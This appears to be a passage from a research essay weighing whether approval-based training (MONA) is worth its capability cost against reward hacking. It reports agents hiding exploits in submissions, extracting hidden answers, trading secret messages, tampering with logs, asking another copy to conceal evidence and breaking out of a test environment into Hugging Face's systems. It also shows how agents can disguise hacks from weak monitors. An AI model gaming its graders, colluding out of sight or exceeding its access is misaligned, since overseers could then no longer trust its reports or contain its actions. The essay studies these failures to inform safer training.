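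Overseers could instead learn from results that the agent did not produce. For example, a company could train its overseer on records of software projects that people completed before the agent existed. Those records can't include the agent's own hacks as apparent successes. But they contain little about strategies that only the agent would try, and people may have manipulated the measurements too. The records must also be independent of the agent's work. In the loan task, another model made the final decision, but it had read what the agent wrote.

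A third possibility is to use outcomes to check the agent but not to score it. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers might use a high-quality evaluation that plays no part in training to test whether MONA really produces a worse agent. But if the agent does badly, the developers will want to change the overseer, and each such change lets some information about outcomes into its approval. They can reduce this risk by examining the failed steps and changing the overseer's standards only when they can explain what was wrong with those standards, though they then give up improvements that they can measure but not explain.

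Lindner told Filan that the MONA team has no general answer to how developers should design the approval signal. He doubted that a project comparing signals would settle it. He preferred to start with a task for which people want the best possible agent, and then find out which kind of approval works for it.

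## Whether agents that stay within approval are too weak to matter

Developers who keep outcomes out of approval give up improvements that they can measure but can't explain. Critics argue that approval therefore either adds too little safety to justify the loss or leaves agents too weak to compete. If an overseer understands an agent's plans well enough to approve the good ones, the overseer can probably also notice when an outcome-trained agent cheats, and the developers can then correct the reward. Approval would lower performance only to prevent hacks that ordinary monitoring catches. If the agent can hide its hacks, approval keeps it close to what the overseer understands, and agents that rivals train on outcomes will overtake it.

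The dilemma assumes that an overseer who can follow single steps can also follow the whole plan. MONA is meant for overseers who can follow the steps but not the plan. The objection therefore depends on how often overseers are in that position, and on how much capability the agent loses when they are.

### Hacks that developers can already catch

One critic argued the first half of the dilemma in an exchange with a MONA author about which safety research deserves funding. The critic guessed that a typical AI system that companies will use to speed up safety research won't have invisible long-term reward hacks. If companies are willing to give up some performance for safety, the critic would rather they used weaker models where possible, or AI control, which means safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get around them. The critic would change this advice if MONA reduced capability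 only slightly and there were decent evidence of invisible, catastrophic hacks that it prevents.

The author replied that developers could see the benefit of MONA without seeing the hack. Suppose outcome-based training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. Nobody notices, and when the program later fails, its owners assume the problem was hard to anticipate. An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn to skip the checks, so developers who compare the two agents find that the MONA agent's code causes fewer bugs, even if they never find out why.

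This is a good answer to the claim that an invisible hack leaves no evidence, but someone has to make the comparison. The critic noted that trying MONA takes substantial resources, and that people who fix failures one at a time rarely suspect that long-term optimization is the common cause. The author agreed and gave another reason to try MONA early. Developers who wait until problems appear will probably get a bad agent, because they won't have learned how to give useful approval.

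Developers also have to do more than catch a hack to correct it. Farquhar and colleagues list four requirements for patching bad behaviour: developers must recognise it, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, be able to replace the running agent with the corrected one, and finish before serious damage occurs. The researchers think it is mostly reasonable to assume that developers can meet these requirements for the systems of early 2025, and they advise improving monitoring before resorting to MONA.

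The paper compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A calculation shows how quickly the treatment can fail. Suppose an agent faces an impossible task, so that giving up honestly earns 0. A hack earns $R$ if the monitor misses it and costs a penalty $P$ if the monitor catches it, which happens with probability $d$. Outcome-based training discourages the hack only if

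$$P > R\,\frac{1-d}{d}$$

With $R = 10$ and a monitor that catches 95% of hacks, any penalty above about 0.53 is enough to deter hacking. If training then teaches the agent to disguise its hacks so that the monitor catches only 20%, the penalty has to exceed 40. The developers may not realise that they need to raise the penalty, because the number of alarms falls just as it would if the agent had become honest.

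### Why Byrnes expects the cost to be enormous

Steven Byrnes argues the other half of the dilemma in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He first wrote the post before the MONA paper existed. It was about a proposal he had heard from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Shah later confirmed that MONA was the same idea. In Karnofsky's version, the AI can think for hours in isolation before it proposes a step. Auditors judge a small sample of proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to each proposal.

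Byrnes agrees that approval-based training avoids reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for power. But for AI capable enough that alignment really matters, he thinks the loss of capability is "potentially infinite", because the AI might be unable to do anything significant. He imagines that the head of Team A insists on this training while Team B builds the most powerful AI it can, and expects Team B to end up far ahead.

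Byrnes begins his argument with the agent's strange incentives. An employee who doesn't care about a project still cares about next week's meeting with the boss, but a perfectly myopic agent cares only about how its next proposal would look in an audit. He compares it to someone who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end when they press Send and that their boss will then judge them on that email alone.

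Such an agent isn't trying to advance the project, so the auditor has to supply all the direction. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. An auditor who hasn't worked on the design can't tell whether the question matters. Confirming that it is reasonable isn't enough, because the agent could ask a thousand or a million similar questions and perhaps only one would help. Byrnes thinks a good enough audit would involve redoing much of the project.

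How serious this is depends on where the agent's proposals come from. Suppose an auditor passes 95% of useful proposals and 5% of useless ones. If only one proposal in 1,000 is useful, the useful share of those that pass is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.9\%$$

If half of the agent's initial proposals are useful, the share is 95%. A language model that has learned from human engineering work starts much closer to this case, because it already tends to ask the questions an engineer would ask. Training would move it away from this habit only where something less useful looked better to the auditor. An overseer who reads the agent's full record also has more context than Byrnes's auditor, who knows little about the work so far.

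Byrnes's second example is harder to answer in this way. An AI working on a laser sensor says it is unsure about a legal safety limit and asks to buy the relevant standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile if the AI really is unsure, but it may already know the answer and be asking because that makes its research look careful. The auditor can judge only whether they would be unsure themselves. This hardly matters for $225. If the request were for a three-month experiment, the auditor could waste a great deal of time by approving it unnecessarily, or do more harm by refusing an experiment the agent needs.

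He adds that the agent will not act for reasons people can't follow, which is the limit that Move 37 illustrates. He assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does within a lifetime, and says his argument might not apply to language models. He thinks that staying within approval might not make the AI that existed when he wrote any less useful, and might even make it more useful. He also worries that his complaints have good answers he hasn't found.

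Another commentator on process-based supervision noted that society already accepts a huge loss of this kind with people. Organisations make their most capable staff explain themselves to managers who understand less, which may waste most of what those staff could do. Byrnes replied that no human manager and employee work the way this training requires. He is right about the incentives, since even an indifferent employee usually wants to avoid trouble later. Still, the comparison shows that people sometimes prefer a much less productive arrangement to losing control.

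### Whether a myopic objective can be powerful enough

Hubinger defended a more ambitious use of myopia in an exchange with several critics. One of them argued from Yudkowsky's position, as the critic understood it, that a plan can't achieve chosen effects far in the future unless something has reasoned about those effects. The critic argued that a model that imitates such reasoning well enough to be useful will also imitate the deception it can lead to, so a model that imitates it too poorly to deceive will be too weak to matter. The critic doubted that a simple restriction like myopia could prevent deception without also preventing useful planning, because both come from choosing means to an end.

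Hubinger's solution was to imitate something that isn't deceptive in the first place, such as HCH, the idealised person who can consult copies of themselves. He accepted that HCH is probably not capable enough and suggested stronger objectives that still look only one step ahead. In one of them, imitative generalization, the model looks for the hypothesis $h$ that maximises

$$P_{\text{HCH}}(h)\times P(\text{data}\mid h)$$

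The first term is how plausible HCH finds the hypothesis before seeing the data, and the second is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose HCH finds one explanation for cracks in a metal part nine times as plausible as another, but the test results are 20 times as likely under the second. The second explanation is then more probable, by 20 to 9, so the model can reach a conclusion that HCH didn't expect.

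This could raise the ceiling on approval, because an overseer could learn new facts from experiments that the agent had no chance to influence. It would help less with new concepts, since HCH has to understand a hypothesis to judge how plausible it is. The critic thought proposals of this kind only push the problem back a step. Another reply, presented as Yudkowsky's, repeated his worry about inexact imitation and added that faithful copies of a trustworthy person won't arrive in time. Hubinger agreed that nobody should amplify a model merely because it seems to behave like a trustworthy person.

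MONA doesn't require an agent that thinks only one step ahead, but the debate still bears on what developers gain by accepting a less capable agent. Byrnes expects a capable agent to form expectations about the future, because these help it predict what auditors will say, and thinks it may come to prefer some futures to others. One-step training will strengthen those preferences as long as they lead to proposals that auditors like. Developers could then accept the whole capability loss and still have an agent that turns against them in an unfamiliar situation.

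### The range between the two horns

There is a range of capability between the two halves of the dilemma in which an overseer can judge each step but can't reliably spot a hack in the whole record. The range begins where multi-step hacks start to escape monitoring. It ends where the agent can deceive the overseer or do serious harm within a single step, or where the overseer can no longer see why useful steps are useful.

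The range begins earlier for longer tasks. In a task of 100 steps, the overseer judges 100 single steps, but there are 161,700 ways to choose three steps that might work together as a hack. With 1,000 steps, there are about 166 million. A monitor wouldn't check every combination, because the steps in most of them are unrelated, but the number of ways to hide a hack still grows much faster than the number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues also suspect that a sequence is harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because the agent can react to what happens after each step.

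The upper end depends mainly on the size of a step. Suppose an overseer needs to see at least 20 commands together to tell what an agent is trying to do. If the agent would need 500 commands to cause a disaster, many step sizes are safe. But if a more capable agent needs only ten, no step size is safe, because any step long enough for the overseer to judge could contain the whole disaster.

An overseer with AI assistants can judge more advanced steps, which raises the upper end of the range. But the assistants can also read whole records and find hacks that monitoring used to miss, which raises the lower end. Assistance therefore widens the range only if it improves the judgement of steps more than the detection of plans.

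Within the range, MONA still has to be worth its cost. Let $h$ be the chance that outcome-based training produces a harmful hack in a project, $v$ the share of such hacks that developers catch and correct in time, $D$ the harm from one that gets through, and $C$ the value lost by using MONA. If MONA prevented all such hacks, and the ones that developers caught did no harm, then it would be worth using when

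$$h(1-v)D > C$$

Suppose the chance of a hack is 20% and using MONA means losing a tenth of the value of a successful project. If developers catch 99% of hacks, MONA is worth using only when an uncaught hack would do more harm than 50 successful projects do good. If they catch half, the harm only needs to exceed the value of one successful project. The first case resembles the critic's picture of AI safety researchers whose hacks are visible. But if an uncaught hack would do enough harm, MONA is worth using even when monitoring is very good, which fits the special cases in which Farquhar and colleagues would use it early.

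### What the hacks of 2026 reveal

When Farquhar and colleagues introduced MONA on their blog, Shah told a commenter that little serious reward hacking was happening, let alone the multi-step kind, and that developers probably didn't want MONA yet. This premise is now out of date. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

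METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
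| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The spread matters for the second half of the dilemma because critics often measure the capability MONA loses by the drop in observed reward. If an agent stopped cheating and changed nothing else, its observed horizon could fall from over 270 hours to about 11 hours without any loss of honest work. A fair estimate of lost capability would compare the actual value of the two agents' work, as the held-out tests did in MONA's coding task.

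METR found the openness of the misbehaviour reassuring, because if OpenAI could find and report cheating, it would probably also find worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR already had some reason to worry, since the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

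These results give some support to the first half of the dilemma, because people noticed a great deal of cheating. But METR can count only the cheating it detects, so the true total might be slightly higher or many times higher.

An incident in July 2026 showed that developers can have evidence of a hack and still not act on it in time. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to exploit software flaws to retrieve a secret answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer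 to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages since May. Late that month, an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the improvised message board, and they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. Testing resumed two days later, after some repairs, and OpenAI didn't detect the larger intrusion until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

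The break-in happened during evaluation, when a different training signal couldn't have stopped it, so the earlier training is more relevant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Agents searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques later. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software package broke into the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward.

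The agent wrote in its reasoning that this might be a problem for the integrity of the grading. A person reading that step would have had good reason to reject it, so an overseer could easily have understood the hack. OpenAI identified the rising trend only in a later review, after it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that developers are able to recognise a hack but still reinforce it, because nobody was looking for it when the agent was rewarded.

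MONA has an advantage here, because a hack the overseer misses gets no credit for its later reward. But its overseer has to examine steps during training, and developers able to do that could put the same effort into monitoring outcome-based training. If that monitoring would have caught the cheating, the incident supports better monitoring, and it supports MONA only to the extent that careful monitors would still have missed hacks or led the agents to hide them.

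Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier, during training, an agent that couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task had tried to break into the internal service to reach them. When honest work gets no reward, hacking can be the best-rewarded option even if it only occasionally goes undetected. An overseer who scores by approval can address this by giving a high score to an agent that reports that it can't do the task. Developers who train on outcomes could also reward such reports if they can tell which tasks are impossible.

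It is still unclear how far training caused the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address its causes. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If later agents hide their hacks better, they will have entered the range in which MONA is useful, but developers will have less evidence of this.

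### Why developers might not adopt it

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post asked why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it worked, since it seemed a scalable way to train agents to use computers. Shah's main answer was that MONA usually lowers observed reward, which made it unattractive while serious reward hacking was rare. He declined to speculate about companies in public because he works at one, but he said he could suggest improvements to any leading AI developer, so companies not adopting a method is weak evidence against it.

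With more hacking, part of that answer no longer applies, but this doesn't show that MONA works well enough to use. The team had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project and found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. Shah expected this to be easier by early 2025, but the core team had moved on to other work. Heath's later experiments used the small grid task again and didn't reduce the uncertainty about how much capability realistic agents would lose under MONA.

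OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident relies heavily on the kinds of safeguard that the funding critic preferred. The company is isolating test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and using much more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning. These measures are easier to add to an existing training system than a new source of approval for every step. They also let the company keep training on outcomes, which risks teaching its agents to avoid the monitors. METR reports that OpenAI avoids training against the models' written reasoning, which reduces that risk.

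Competition can magnify even a small loss of capability if agents help build their successors. Suppose Team B's agents improve by 10% a month, and Team A's by 8% because Team A uses a safer method. After one month Team A is less than 2% behind, but after two years it is about 36% behind. If the safer method instead makes each agent 20% less useful without slowing improvement, the gap stays at 20%. Critics and proponents of MONA rarely say which effect they expect. Byrnes's examples suggest slower improvement, since he thinks approval makes it harder for an agent to find things out.

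In another discussion, a supporter of process-based training argued that a developer who didn't care about capability could just not build dangerous systems, and that safer training methods are useful because they reduce how much people have to give up. The supporter preferred smaller models trained on an overseer's judgement to larger models that only imitate people, and thought the smaller models might be more competitive at a similar level of risk. Another participant thought that seeking approval was more likely to cause problems than making an imitator larger, though neither seemed very dangerous to them.

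Farquhar hopes that a coalition will support systems that are good enough instead of as powerful as possible, provided that people are confident they can still have the nice things they want. He calls this "a hope and a gamble; not a guarantee". Such a coalition wouldn't need MONA to match outcome-based training, as long as it was good enough for what the members want. If Byrnes is right that approval prevents an agent from doing anything significant, the members would have few benefits to share.

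After the incident, OpenAI delayed its largest-scale reinforcement learning runs and said that it would pace capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. This shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept slower progress for safety, at least after a serious failure. A delay is an easier sacrifice than MONA, though, because the developer can return to its strongest training method afterwards. A coalition's members would have to keep forgoing that method and trust their rivals to do the same. The critic in the funding exchange wanted companies to disclose more about how they train their models, so that outsiders could notice problems that long-term optimization might be causing. The MONA author doubted that companies would disclose enough, because of security and commercial competition. The same secrecy would make it hard for a coalition to check whether a member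 had gone back to training on outcomes.
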